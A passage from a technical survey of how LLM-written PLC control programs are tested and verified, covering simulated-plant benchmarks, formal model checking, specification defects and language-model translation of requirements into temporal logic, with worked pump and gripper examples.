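If both conditions hold, the second line overwrites the first and the setpoint is 500. Tu and colleagues found this by reading the code, not by running it. SemaPLC's first version had a different error. It used 2,500 in both cases, which showed up in a test run that forced low flow and should have given 500. The model then corrected the selection, and new runs confirmed the fix in the low-flow and fault cases.

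Testing each condition separately would not have exposed the fault in Agents4PLC's program, since low flow alone gives a setpoint of 500 and a transmitter fault alone gives 2,500. Only a test with both conditions TRUE fails. A model checker would check that combination automatically, given the property that the setpoint is 2,500 whenever the transmitter has failed.

### Running compared with proving

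Running the code handles timers, on which the formal judge in Tu and colleagues' benchmark reached no verdict, and compares every output without anyone having to write a property for each. But the result holds only for the inputs in the scenario. Chang and Khan had Claude reconstruct 47 control programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs. Over the 4,000 recorded scans, 43 reconstructions matched the original exactly. On new inputs designed to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault, only 12 did. Claude had no written requirement, so programs written from one should do better outside the recorded inputs. Still, a perfect match over thousands of scans can hide serious errors, and most CycleBench tasks have far fewer scans.

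The comparison also treats the reference program as the specification, including any mistakes in it. If the original pump program were the reference, a version that kept the pump off when the tank was full would fail the comparison. Thirty of Chang and Khan's original programs came with 275 stated properties in total, and the programs violated two of them. One program let the operator set a "high-high" alarm limit below the "high" limit.

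The inputs in a CycleBench scenario follow a fixed script, so HighLevel turns TRUE in a preset scan whether or not the pump has been running. A script without ripples would not expose the program that switches the pump on and off with them.

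## Experiments with a simulated plant

In a real plant, a program's inputs depend partly on its earlier outputs. The October 2026 benchmark *PLCWorld* therefore replaces the fixed script of inputs with simulated equipment that responds to the program.

### The program and the plant in a loop

After each scan, the simulator applies the program's outputs to the equipment, moves time forward by one scan and works out where every device and part now is. It then calculates the inputs for the next scan. If C stands for the program's stored variables, X for its inputs, Y for its outputs and P for the state of the plant, one round looks like this:

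```
(C′, Y) = Program(C, X)
P′      = Plant(P, Y, conditions)
X′      = Sensors(P′)
```

Engineers call this a closed loop. In an open-loop test or proof, the inputs are scripted or unconstrained, so the program can't affect them.

Half of the 100 tasks involve moving devices into position, and half involve picking up, moving and handing over parts. An easy task has one basic function, such as pushing a product out of a pocket. A medium task combines several functions in one job, and a hard task has independent jobs competing for the same equipment. The language model gets a description of the equipment, the meaning of every signal, the range of response times and the safety constraints.

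Each finished program runs under several conditions, which differ in starting state, response times or incoming requests. This gives 473 cases in total. The simulator judges each case in two ways:

- Task success means that the plant reaches the required state before the deadline, with all required steps in the right order. A program that merely reports completion does not succeed.
- A safety violation means that the program breaks a stated constraint at any point, for example by moving a device into a space that another one occupies. A case can succeed and still contain a violation.

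A third measure, the execution gap, covers only programs that pass a preliminary check. It is the share of their cases that end in failure, a violation or both:

```
Execution gap = accepted cases with a failure or violation / all accepted cases
```

The preliminary check is weak. It confirms that the simulator can read the program and that the inputs and outputs are declared correctly, but it does not use an outside compiler or model checker.

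The researchers tested their judge with programs whose results they knew. Their reference programs succeeded without a violation in all 473 cases. They also wrote 542 faulty programs, each designed to break a particular rule, and the judge caught every one under at least one condition.

### The gripper that lifts too early

One typical failure involves a gripper that has to take hold of a part before a lift raises it. In simplified form, the program might be:

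```
Grip := Grip OR Start;
GripTimer(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms);
Lift := GripTimer.Q;
```

The commands come in the right order. But suppose the gripper takes between 100 and 200 milliseconds to close, as it does in one of the tasks. If it needs 120, the program works. If it needs 180, the lift starts 30 milliseconds too early and leaves the part behind. The program should wait for the sensor that detects a held part:

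```
Lift := Grip AND Holding;
```

A model checker could also find this fault, given the property that Lift is never TRUE while Holding is FALSE. The simulator can find it without that property, because the task fails when the part stays on the table, but only if the gripper is slow in one of the simulated conditions.

### Results for six models

Each model wrote three programs per task directly from the description, with no feedback. The table combines both groups of tasks. The last two columns cover only cases whose programs passed the preliminary check.

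| Model | Easy, success (%) | Medium, success (%) | Hard, success (%) | Cases with a violation (%) | Execution gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 24.5 | 16.6 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5 | 82.6 | 13.7 | 14.9 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9 | 68.7 | 19.2 | 21.1 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1 | 71.7 | 3.1 | 26.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5 | 50.8 | 1.2 | 27.1 | 46.9 |
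| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 87.7 |

Newer models have since overtaken all six, and nobody appears to have published results for them on this benchmark.

GPT-5.5's success rate was 24.51 percent on hard tasks, compared with about 84 percent on the others. The need to coordinate several jobs may explain the lower rate, but hard tasks are also much bigger. The hard positioning tasks average 128 input and output signals, compared with nine for the easy ones. CycleBench scores also fell sharply as programs got longer, so size alone could explain a good part of the drop.

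The execution gap can be misleading when models differ in how many programs pass the preliminary check. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a smaller gap than GPT-5.5, but the check rejected its programs in 18 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for GPT-5.5. Across all cases, including the rejected ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded without a violation in 61.5 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 57.2 percent. GPT-4o's very low scores are also due in large part to this check, which rejected its programs in 85 percent of cases.

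Giving failing programs more time rarely helped. Across all models and workflows, 3,331 cases ran and went wrong, and in 2,429 of them the program missed a deadline. When the researchers doubled the time allowed for the whole task, only 45 of the 2,429 succeeded. Some of the others missed shorter deadlines within the task, which the researchers did not extend, but many programs were probably stuck.

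### The four workflows

The researchers also adapted LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC to these tasks and ran each once with GPT-5.5. The first row shows a single run of GPT-5.5 without a workflow.

| Workflow | Easy, success (%) | Medium, success (%) | Hard, success (%) | All, success (%) | Cases with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 80.2 | 27.1 | 61.1 | 19.2 |
| LLM4PLC | 81.1 | 80.7 | 17.1 | 57.9 | 19.4 |
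| Agents4PLC | 78.3 | 74.6 | 11.8 | 52.9 | 18.0 |
| AutoPLC | 88.7 | 81.2 | 25.9 | 63.0 | 15.6 |
| SemaPLC | 82.1 | 79.7 | 10.6 | 55.4 | 19.1 |

None of the workflows was clearly better than GPT-5.5 on its own. AutoPLC's lead of 1.9 percentage points is well within the margin of error, and all four did worse on the hard tasks. They also used more tokens. In a separate measurement on 18 tasks, SemaPLC typically used about 45 times as many as direct generation.

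This result is surprising because SemaPLC came first in Tu and colleagues' own tests, although its lead in their plant-based test was narrow with GPT-5.5. Here, its own checks, which include test runs, passed on 89 of the 100 tasks, but those programs succeeded in only 242 of 414 cases (58 percent) and caused violations in 81. On CycleBench, its acceptance gate accepted only a quarter of the programs, and 92 percent of those were correct. In both settings, SemaPLC had no simulated plant to run its tests against.

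Whether a program compiled also did not reliably predict what would happen in the plant. A compiler accepted 94 of AutoPLC's final programs, but 40 percent of the cases for those programs ended in a failure or a violation.

### What the formal checks did in Agents4PLC

In the adapted Agents4PLC, the language model writes the properties without seeing the code. The researchers recorded how the formal checks ended and what the final programs did in the plant:

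| Outcome of the formal check | Tasks | Successful cases | Cases with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All properties verified | 11 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| A property still violated after the last attempt | 14 | 49 of 53 | 0 of 53 |
| A property held only trivially after the last attempt | 6 | 16 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Timeout | 69 | 148 of 354 | 85 of 354 |

The success rate rose from 42 percent in the first row to 92.5 percent in the last, and violations were eliminated, but verification may not be the reason. The programs in the second row had the same success rate as those in the first and also had no violations, although the model checker had rejected them. Perhaps many of the rejected programs were correct and the properties were wrong, as in GSI's access system.

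The two groups more likely differ because their tasks were not equally hard. Agents4PLC failed in 150 of its 170 hard cases. Only 17 failures occurred outside the timeout group, so at least 133 of the 206 failures in that group came from hard tasks. A hard task tends to need a larger program, which is more likely to be wrong and takes longer to check. The two groups would therefore differ even if the model checker had no effect on the code.

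As in the formal benchmark, there was no run without the model checker to measure that effect. An easier first step would be to check how GPT-5.5's direct programs did on the 11 verified tasks, using the programs and records in the benchmark's public release.

The number of timeouts is a significant result. All 69 programs had compiled, but the model checker could not finish within the 120 seconds allowed for each attempt. In 55 cases, the last recorded check was about the range of a number. More time might not help much. When the researchers gave LLM4PLC's 63 timed-out checks 300 seconds each, 61 timed out again, although LLM4PLC checks a different kind of model.

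### A verified program that never lets go

All three failures among the verified programs came from one task, MAT-E02, in which a gripper starts out holding a part and has to release it onto a receiver already in place. The input X22 confirms that the receiver has received the part.

GPT-5.5 took this input to mean that the receiver was ready. In simplified form, with Received for X22 and Open for the command that opens the gripper, its program was:

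```
Open := Request AND Received;
```

The gripper opens only after Received turns TRUE, but Received can't turn TRUE until the gripper releases the part. In all three cases, the gripper held the part for the full 1,600 scans.

The model had written the same misreading into the properties. In simplified form, one of them was "Open is never TRUE while Received is FALSE". GPT-5.5's program satisfies this property, but a correct program would have violated it, and the workflow would have sent that program back for repair.

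The model checker's result was correct for its model, which treated Received as a free input that can turn TRUE in any scan. The gripper does open in that model, so even a check of whether it can open at all would have passed. A gripper that stays closed cannot drop anything, so no safety constraint could reveal the problem.

This is a common-mode failure because the same model misread the same sentence twice. The researchers examined only this example in detail, so it is unknown how often such failures happen.

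### Adding a plant rule and a liveness property

A formal check can find this deadlock if it includes what the gripper does to the part. The rule is that Received turns TRUE after the gripper opens, and not before. In the notation used earlier for the pump, the model becomes:

```
Open := FALSE;
Received := FALSE;
WHILE TRUE DO
    Request  := ANY;
    Received := Received OR Open;
    Open     := Request AND Received;
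END_WHILE;
```

The line for Received is the plant rule, and it uses the value of Open from the previous scan. Both variables start as FALSE. If both are FALSE at the end of one scan, both are FALSE at the end of the next, whatever the value of Request. The gripper therefore never opens.

The original property still passes because it only forbids the gripper from opening at the wrong time. The specification also needs a liveness property, which requires that the receiver eventually has the part after every request. With this property added, the checker returns an endless run in which somebody requests the release and nothing happens. Changing the program to `Open := Request;` makes the property hold, because the gripper opens in the same scan as the request and Received turns TRUE in the next scan.

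Neither the plant rule nor the liveness property is enough alone. The table shows the result for the liveness property under three assumptions about Received:

| Assumption | Original program | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|
| Received can change at any time | Fails | Fails |
| Received turns TRUE at some point after every request | Holds | Holds |
| Received turns TRUE after the gripper opens, and not before | Fails | Holds |

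The second assumption is easy to make by mistake. An engineer who sees a counterexample in which a sensor never responds may well add the assumption that it eventually does, which would hide the deadlock. A language model that treats Received as meaning "ready" would probably make the same assumption. The plant rule should therefore come from the equipment's documentation or from someone who knows the sensor.

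For tools that don't support liveness, such as ESBMC-PLC, a reachability check would also work here. With the plant rule in the model, the checker would report that the gripper can never open.

Liveness properties can reveal other problems in a closed loop. *Combining closed-loop test generation and execution by means of model checking* describes a lift controller that always sends the car up when there are calls from both above and below. If the calls never stop, passengers on the lower floor wait for ever. The paper also describes a check on a machine that picks up parts and sets them down. The property checked is close to the one MAT-E02 needed, and requires that each part on an input tray is eventually taken and then put on the output tray.

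But adding the plant makes the model larger. The pick-and-place model has about 2.6 billion states with four horizontal cylinders, and with five the researchers could not even count the states within 24 hours.

### Formal models of physical processes

The rule for the gripper needs only TRUE and FALSE. Tanks, heaters and vehicles change continuously, so their models need equations. Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019), in *HyPLC*, provided an early example, using a program from a water-treatment test plant. Water flows through a valve into one tank, and a pump moves it through a second valve into another. If *x₁* and *x₂* are the water levels, *f₁* and *f₂* the flow rates, and V₁, V₂ and P are 1 when a valve is open or the pump is on, then the levels change at these rates:

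```
x₁′ = V₁·f₁ − V₂·P·f₂
x₂′ = V₂·P·f₂
```

Here the prime marks a rate of change, not the next scan. HyPLC translates the ST program into a form that the theorem prover KeYmaera X can combine with these equations. The goal was to prove that both levels always stay within their limits.

The original program failed. It closes the inlet valve when the first tank reaches a trigger level below the limit. Suppose the trigger is at 980 millimetres, the limit is at 1,000, and the program runs once per second. At 979 millimetres, the valve stays open for another second. If the inflow raises the level by 25 millimetres in that time, the water reaches 1,004. An open-loop proof that the valve closes at the trigger level would have missed this failure, because the program does close the valve at that level.

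The repaired program compares the inflow with the space left in the tank:

```
IF f1 > (HH - x1) / interval THEN V1 := 0; END_IF;
```

HH is the upper limit. In the example, 25 is more than (1000 − 979) / 1 = 21, so the valve closes in time. With this change and a similar one for the second valve and the pump, KeYmaera X proved the property for any number of scans.

The proof relies on the equations and assumes that numbers have unlimited precision, that the flow stays constant between scans, and that the valve stops the flow the moment the program closes it. A real valve may take several seconds. This delay matters more for the repaired program than for the original, because the repaired program lets the water rise closer to the limit when the inflow is slow. It could therefore overfill a real tank despite the proof, which would make it verified-but-wrong logic.

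Garcia and colleagues also compared both programs with four days of recordings from the test plant. The recorded valve and pump commands differed from the original program's on 439 occasions and from the repaired program's on 238. This compares only the commands, so it doesn't show how the water would have behaved if the repaired program had controlled the plant.

More recent methods can include several controllers. *Formal Analysis of Networked PLC Controllers Interacting with Physical Environments* (Lee and Bae, 2025) combines ST programs, physical equations and delayed messages between PLCs. In one example, two PLCs pump water between two tanks and exchange messages so that they don't both pump at once. The analysis found no way for the levels to leave their permitted range, but it covered only 20 milliseconds of operation, and a tank usually takes minutes to overflow.

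### What a simulated plant can miss

Simulation can cover much longer periods than this kind of analysis, but each run follows only one course of events. Manufacturers already use it. In a method that So, Nam and colleagues describe for car production lines, an emulated PLC exchanges signals with a 3D model of the line. The value of a passed test depends on the quality of the plant model.

*PLCWorld* does not compare its simulated equipment with measurements from real machines. The simulator tracks positions, timing and which device holds a part, but not contact forces or bending. It could therefore miss a gripper that squeezes too hard or lets a smooth part slip. Four practitioners reviewed the task descriptions, which makes gross errors less likely, but they did not test the physics.

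The benchmark is also limited by its test conditions, which average fewer than five per task and all fall within the operating range stated in the task's description. The gripper with the fixed wait would pass if none of its conditions included a slow response. Many interlocks exist for situations outside the normal range, such as a jammed part or a broken sensor, and the benchmark may provide little evidence about these.

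The results for the four workflows also need some caution, because the original workflows might have done better. The public version of Agents4PLC lacked some of its prompts and control software, so the researchers rebuilt it from the paper. They ran LLM4PLC without the human feedback it was designed for and left out a part of AutoPLC that learns from correct programs.

These limits apply more to the exact scores than to the failures. A real gripper could also take 180 milliseconds to close, and a real receipt sensor would not respond before the part arrived.

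### Commands that depend on the state of the plant

Language models can also pass on operators' commands to a running machine, which raises a similar problem. The same command, "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", may be fine when a light curtain is clear and dangerous when someone has reached through it.

*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested four small open models on 15 such commands. Each command came with two machine states, one where the model should allow the command and one where it should refuse. A model got credit for a command only if it answered correctly for both states.

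| Model | Command only | With safety rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Without the machine state, any model, however capable, gets exactly the same text twice, so it can answer correctly both times only by chance. The scores in the last column are less general, because the test was small and current models are much stronger. The state values were also complete and up to date, and no command ran on a real or simulated machine.

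Ordinary pass rates can hide this problem. Given only the command, Mistral Small refused everything and Mistral 7B allowed everything. Because 33 of the 50 test cases called for a refusal, Mistral Small scored 66 percent and Mistral 7B scored 34 percent, although neither could tell a safe situation from a dangerous one.

A simple program that applied the safety rules to the state values got all 15 pairs right. This was expected, since the same rules defined the correct answers, but it means the final decision doesn't need a language model. Taukoor and colleagues recommend that a system translate the command, read the machine's current state from a trusted source and check the rules before changing anything. The state can still change between the check and the action, for example if someone reaches through the light curtain, so the controller has to keep its own interlocks.

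## Studies of how specifications are written and where they go wrong

Model checkers, scan-by-scan comparisons and simulated plants all check a program against somebody's statement of what it should do. If that statement is wrong, a faulty program can pass. In MAT-E02, for example, a gripper program passed even though it never let go of its part. Engineers have several ways to write specifications, and they can now also use language models. Researchers have begun to measure how often the resulting specifications are wrong.

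### What a specification has to contain

A usable specification for control code needs at least seven kinds of content. The examples are for the pump:

| Content | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | The pump never runs while the tank is full | The tank overflows |
| Required responses, with deadlines | The pump starts within 100 milliseconds of Start | A program that never starts the pump passes |
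| Priorities between commands | A full tank overrides manual mode | The order of two lines decides |
| Start-up and reset | After a power cut, the pump stays off until someone presses Start | The pump restarts while someone is working on it |
| Sensor meanings | Stop is TRUE while someone presses the button | With the opposite wiring, the pump never starts |
| Fault behaviour | If the level sensor's cable breaks, the pump stops | HighLevel stays FALSE and the pump keeps filling |
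| Assumptions about the plant | The pump stops within a second of the command | A proved program still overfills the tank |

Experienced engineers supply much of this from memory, so nobody notices that the document lacks it. The review checklist that Tu and colleagues wrote for SemaPLC covers several of these items, as well as how the program treats a value exactly at a limit, whether it keeps regulating using a failed sensor, and when someone may bypass a start condition. The treatment of a value at the limit matters because "above 80 percent" and "80 percent or above" are different properties.

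### One requirement and two mistranslations

Take the sentence "The pump must not run while the tank is full." Many tools express such requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes endless runs of a program, here one scan at a time. It adds these operators to AND, OR and NOT:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p holds in this scan and every later one |
| F p | p holds in this scan or a later one |
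| X p | p holds in the next scan |
| p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds in every scan before that |

With → for "if … then", the requirement becomes:

```
G (HighLevel → ¬Pump)
```

Few automation engineers write temporal logic formulas. NASA's tool FRET generates them from a restricted form of English called FRETish, and CERN and NASA have connected FRET to PLCverif. In FRETish, the requirement that the pump be off whenever the level is high is written "Whenever HighLevel the controller shall immediately satisfy !Pump", where ! means NOT.

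Small changes to this sentence weaken it. Fink, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Verifying PLC Programs via Monitors*, explain that "Whenever" applies in every scan where the condition is TRUE, while "Upon" applies only when the condition becomes TRUE or is TRUE at the very start. According to Ádám, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Verification of Programmable Logic Controller Programs against Structured Natural Language Requirements*, "if" and "when" in that position mean the same as "upon". So "If HighLevel the controller shall immediately satisfy !Pump" looks right but covers only the first scan in which the tank is full. This faulty program satisfies it:

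```
Rising   := HighLevel AND NOT OldLevel;
OldLevel := HighLevel;
Run      := (Start OR Run) AND NOT Stop AND NOT Rising;
Pump     := Run;
```

The pump stops when the water reaches the sensor. If the operator then presses Start again, it runs with the tank full.

The second mistake is to leave out "immediately". FRET takes a missing time as "eventually", which gives:

```
G (HighLevel → F ¬Pump)
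```

The following program satisfies this formula, although it lets the pump run for another minute after the tank is full:

```
Full := HighLevel OR (Full AND Run);
Delay(IN := Full, PT := T#60s);
Run  := (Start OR Run) AND NOT Stop AND NOT Delay.Q;
Pump := Run;
```

Both mistranslations produce properties that are too weak, so the model checker returns a proof and nobody has a reason to look again. A property that is too strict produces a counterexample, and an engineer may find the mistake by examining it. Errors that weaken a property are therefore more dangerous, except in an automatic repair loop, where a property that is too strict can lead the language model to break correct code.

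### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

An implication is TRUE whenever its condition is FALSE, so a property whose condition never occurs holds trivially, or vacuously.

The usual check is a reachability witness, a run in which the condition occurs. For the interlock, a good witness is a scan in which Run and HighLevel are both TRUE, because the interlock itself keeps the pump off only in that case.

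A stronger check is repeatability, which requires that the program can return to a given state from any state it reaches. Suppose a program blocks the pump after the tank first fills and has no reset. It passes a check that the pump can run, since the pump runs until the tank fills, but it fails repeatability because the pump can never run again.

Engineers can also check a property by changing it so that it should fail. In a safety program for ELISA, a small proton accelerator at CERN, the controller may ground the system only after both power supplies have been off for a set time, which the program measures with a two-second timer. Fink and colleagues proved the property for 0.5 and 2 seconds, then tried 3 seconds, and the property failed as they expected. If the 3-second version had also passed, the first two proofs would have been weak evidence that the program waits long enough.

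### Sets of properties with gaps

Each property may be correct while the set as a whole leaves something out. One way to find gaps is to damage a correct program on purpose and see whether any property fails. Researchers call the damaged versions mutants. The repaired pump program was:

```
Run  := (Start OR Run) AND NOT Stop;
Pump := Run OR Manual;
Pump := Pump AND NOT HighLevel;
```

Suppose its specification has three properties:

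- Interlock: the pump never runs while the tank is full.
- Stop: outside manual mode, the pump is off while someone presses Stop.
- Hold: if someone pressed Start without Stop in the previous scan, and now nobody presses Stop and the tank is not full, the pump runs.

The table shows what they find:

| Change to the program | Interlock | Stop | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the last line | Caught | Missed | Missed |
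| Remove AND NOT Stop | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Remove OR Run | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Change OR to AND in the second line | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Remove OR Manual | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The interlock property alone catches one of the five mutants, and all three properties together catch four. The fifth survives because no property requires manual mode to work, so the engineer knows what to add. Dantas and colleagues found that the supplied properties caught 27 percent of the changes that mattered, which suggests that such gaps are common.

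Mutants only reveal gaps in the specification that involve things the program already does. The pump program has no timer to deal with ripples, and making small changes to it won't reveal that it needs one. Finding that kind of omission takes somebody who knows the plant, preferably someone who did not write the specification.

On ELISA, engineers formalised 15 safety requirements during the design phase. Checking them exposed bugs in the design and inaccuracies in the formalised requirements. One violation came from an incomplete safety specification, which allowed the program to switch on the radio-frequency power without the required signal from a pressure switch. The beam can lower the oxygen level and raise the ozone level in the confined space around the experiment, so this omission could have endangered staff and visitors.

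### An audit of a benchmark

Before Tu and colleagues used the published Agents4PLC benchmark, they had PLC engineers audit its 117 tasks in three rounds. The engineers found defects in the properties or constants of 43 tasks (37 percent). After further review, the researchers revised 53 tasks in all, partly to clarify underspecified requirements.

The defects affect scores in different ways:

| Defect | Example for the pump | Effect on the score |
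|---|---|---|
| Tautology | The pump is on or off | Every program gains a point |
| Contradiction | With the tank full, the pump is both on and off | No useful program can pass |
| Wrong constant | The alarm sounds at 90 percent, where the requirement says 80 | Correct programs fail |
| Unsupported threshold | The pump starts within 50 milliseconds, where the requirement sets no limit | Some correct programs fail |
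| Duplicate | The interlock, stated twice | One behaviour counts double |

A low error rate per property can produce this result. If each task has five properties and defects occur independently, a defect in about one property in eleven would spoil 37 percent of the tasks. Results from the uncorrected tasks therefore need cautious interpretation. A single wrong constant in a plant's own specification could do more harm than one in a benchmark. The audit shows that specialists find many of these defects when they look, but it does not show how many they missed.

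### Requirement patterns and FRET

PLCverif has eight sentence patterns. All but one look only at the end of a scan:

| Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Implication | If A holds, B holds in the same scan |
| Invariant | A always holds |
| Forbidden state | A never holds |
| State change during a cycle | If A holds at the start of a scan, B holds at its end |
| State change between cycles | If A holds in one scan and B in the next, C also holds in that next scan |
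| Reachability | A can hold |
| Repeatability | A can always hold again |
| Leads to | If A holds, B held in an earlier scan |

The patterns prevent mistakes in notation but not in meaning. In most temporal logic, for example, "A leads to B" means that B follows A, but in this pattern B comes first. None of the patterns sets a deadline of several scans or milliseconds, so they can't express "the pump starts within 100 milliseconds".

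A sentence in FRET can state when a requirement applies, what triggers it, which component it concerns, how soon the response must come and what the response is. The choices for scope, trigger and timing give 160 combinations, each with its own formula. FRET's developers have formally proved that their algorithm produces formulas with the intended meaning, but the engineer still has to choose the right sentence.

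FRET has a simulator in which engineers set signals on a timeline and see whether the formula accepts them. An engineer who makes HighLevel TRUE for three scans and Pump TRUE in the third would find that the "if" version of the interlock accepts the overflow. Ádám and colleagues used the simulator for a safety function that must shut down the power supply of a superconducting magnet. The function's condition combines eight input signals in nested brackets and is hard to check by eye.

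Checking real-time deadlines took further work because the model checker NuSMV counts steps instead of milliseconds. Fink and colleagues' version of PLCverif turns a FRET formula into a monitor with counters, which made it possible to check ELISA's two-second delay. The method relies on an assumed scan time, in this case 100 milliseconds.

Good tools don't help if the source document is incomplete. Two properties that Fink and colleagues took from the documentation of CERN's OnOff block failed because that documentation was incomplete.

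### Cause-and-effect tables

Process engineers often specify safety logic as a table with causes in the rows and effects in the columns. A small one for the tank could look like this:

| Cause | Pump off | Inlet valve closed | Alarm on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank full | X | X | X |
| Emergency stop | X | X | |
| Level sensor fault | X | | X |

Each cross becomes an implication, such as "if the tank is full, the pump is off", so this table gives seven properties. Operators and process engineers can review the table without learning any logic, and an empty cell at least makes people ask whether a cross belongs there.

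However, a program that always keeps the pump off, the valve closed and the alarm on satisfies all seven properties. The specification must also state the reverse conditions, for example that the alarm sounds only if the tank is full or the sensor has failed. This matters in practice, as shown by VTT's findings on equipment that acts when it should not. A plain table also leaves out delays and resets unless someone adds notes.

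### Recorded traces of an existing controller

Some plants have no usable specification and have lost the source code, but they still have records of what the controller did. Chang and Khan developed Trace2ST for this situation. Software condenses each recording to a summary of 7 to 20 kilobytes, with hints such as "this output rises when the pressure falls below that value". Claude then writes a program. The software replays the recorded inputs through it and returns any mismatches to Claude, up to three times.

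The recovered programs' poor results on rare behaviour seem to have come mainly from gaps in the recordings. For 31 programs, the researchers added a second recording in which they deliberately triggered resets, limits and faults. On further inputs of that kind, the recovered programs then matched the original on an average of 98 percent of scans, up from 80 percent. In another program, the recording showed only that a delay lasted at least a certain time. Claude assumed one second, but the true value was 1.5 seconds.

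Claude might have remembered the programs, since they are public. To test this, the researchers secretly replaced ten of them with mutants under the old names. The recovered programs agreed with the mutants on 98 percent of scans and with the originals on 41 percent, so Claude was mainly working from the recordings.

The method also worked on data from a water-treatment testbed with real controllers and a simulated plant. The recovered program reproduced the valve and pump commands almost perfectly on new data. When someone manipulated the pump, the recorded command differed from the program's. An alarm based on this difference caught the attack with 12 false alarms in 64 hours, compared with 489 for an alarm based on a fixed range for the raw signal.

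A recovered program is a useful description of what the old controller does, especially for checking that a replacement behaves the same way. But it is a poor source of safety requirements, because it copies the old controller's faults and a recording of ordinary operation may not contain a single emergency stop. Engineers can't safely trigger every missing situation on a running plant.

### Translation by language models

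Language models can translate free text directly into formulas. In 2025 the best method was far more accurate than simply asking a model for the formula, but it still made too many errors to use unchecked. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 112 requirements from two spacecraft control systems. Two experts independently wrote a reference formula for each requirement, and a senior engineer reviewed the results.

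When asked directly, GPT-4o got 49 of the 112 right, or 43.8 percent. It found 98.5 percent of the relevant signals and conditions, so its errors were mostly in how it combined them. The researchers' method, Req2LTL, therefore has the model break each sentence into a tree of smaller parts, then uses fixed rules to turn the tree into a formula. This raised GPT-4o's score to 88.4 percent, with 13 errors, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 86.6 percent. With Req2LTL but without the tree, GPT-4o scored 65.2 percent.

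A project needs many correct properties at once. If errors are independent, the chance that ten translations are all right is:

```
0.884¹⁰ ≈ 0.29
```

The chance that a set of ten requirements yields no wrong formulas is about 29 percent. For 24 requirements, the number in CERN's magnet-test project, it is about 5 percent. Errors probably cluster in long, complicated requirements, which would make an error-free set of ten somewhat more likely. But more than one formula in ten would be wrong on average.

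Engineers corrected all 13 errors within ten minutes using a diagram of the tree, but they had reference formulas that showed where the errors were. On a new project, someone would first have to review all 112 translations to find the errors.

The score also has two limits that matter for control code. The researchers left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because LTL cannot express them. The reference formulas are also open to question. In one requirement, an aircraft-style navigation system averages the angles from two modules "unless" it switches to one module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula translates "unless" as U (until), which requires one of those two events to happen eventually. A mission on which both modules keep working and GPS never returns would therefore violate the formula, even though the original sentence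 allows it.

### The August 2026 study of unstructured requirements

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested newer models with only two worked examples and no special method. The study used 15 requirements chosen from seven software specifications. Six models translated each requirement five times, which produced 450 formulas to judge by hand.

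| Model | Right at first attempt (%) | At least one right in five (%) | Identical formulas between runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83 | 93 | 37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81 | 93 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 87 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 93 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69 | 93 | 50 |
| GPT 5-mini | 63 | 87 | 43 |

The average for a first attempt was 74 percent. Newer models now outperform all six. A comparison with Req2LTL is unreliable because the requirements were different. The marking was strict in places, since a formula could lose credit for defining a condition it never used. The third column of the table counts cases where at least one of the five formulas was right, which helps only if somebody can tell which one.

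Agreement between runs does not reliably indicate accuracy. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways.

The hardest requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. Only 17 percent of the formulas were right. A typical wrong one said that if automatic mode is on and neither special condition holds, the override becomes available. If a special condition does hold, the left side of the implication is FALSE and the formula is TRUE, even if the program allows the override. The formula therefore doesn't forbid anything. The same mistake for the pump would be:

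```
G ((Manual ∧ ¬HighLevel) → Pump)
```

This formula specifies that manual mode works while the tank is not full. The original pump program satisfies it but still overfills the tank in manual mode, so the exception needs a second formula, which is the interlock itself.

### Sentences with more than one meaning

Some errors come from the sentence rather than the translator. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which has at least three readings:

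| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| In the same step | G (request → grant) |
| In the next step | G (request → X grant) |
| At some later step | G (request → X F grant) |

No translator can know which one the author meant. A tool can at least show the alternatives and ask.

Andresel and colleagues also check automatically whether any run can satisfy a set of formulas together, and return the conflicting formulas if none can. This check would miss a conflict that arises only for certain inputs. For example, a run can satisfy both "Stop always stops the pump" and "in manual mode, the pump runs if the tank is not full" as long as nobody presses Stop in manual mode. If somebody does while the tank is not full, no program can satisfy both. Finding such a conflict requires a realizability check, which tests whether some program could meet the requirements for every possible input. FRET supports these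 checks.

### SpecVerify

A property also has to refer to the right variables in the code. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Farrell and colleagues tested a workflow called SpecVerify on 58 requirements for nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received each requirement and the C code (41 to 251 lines) and wrote assertions for the model checker ESBMC.

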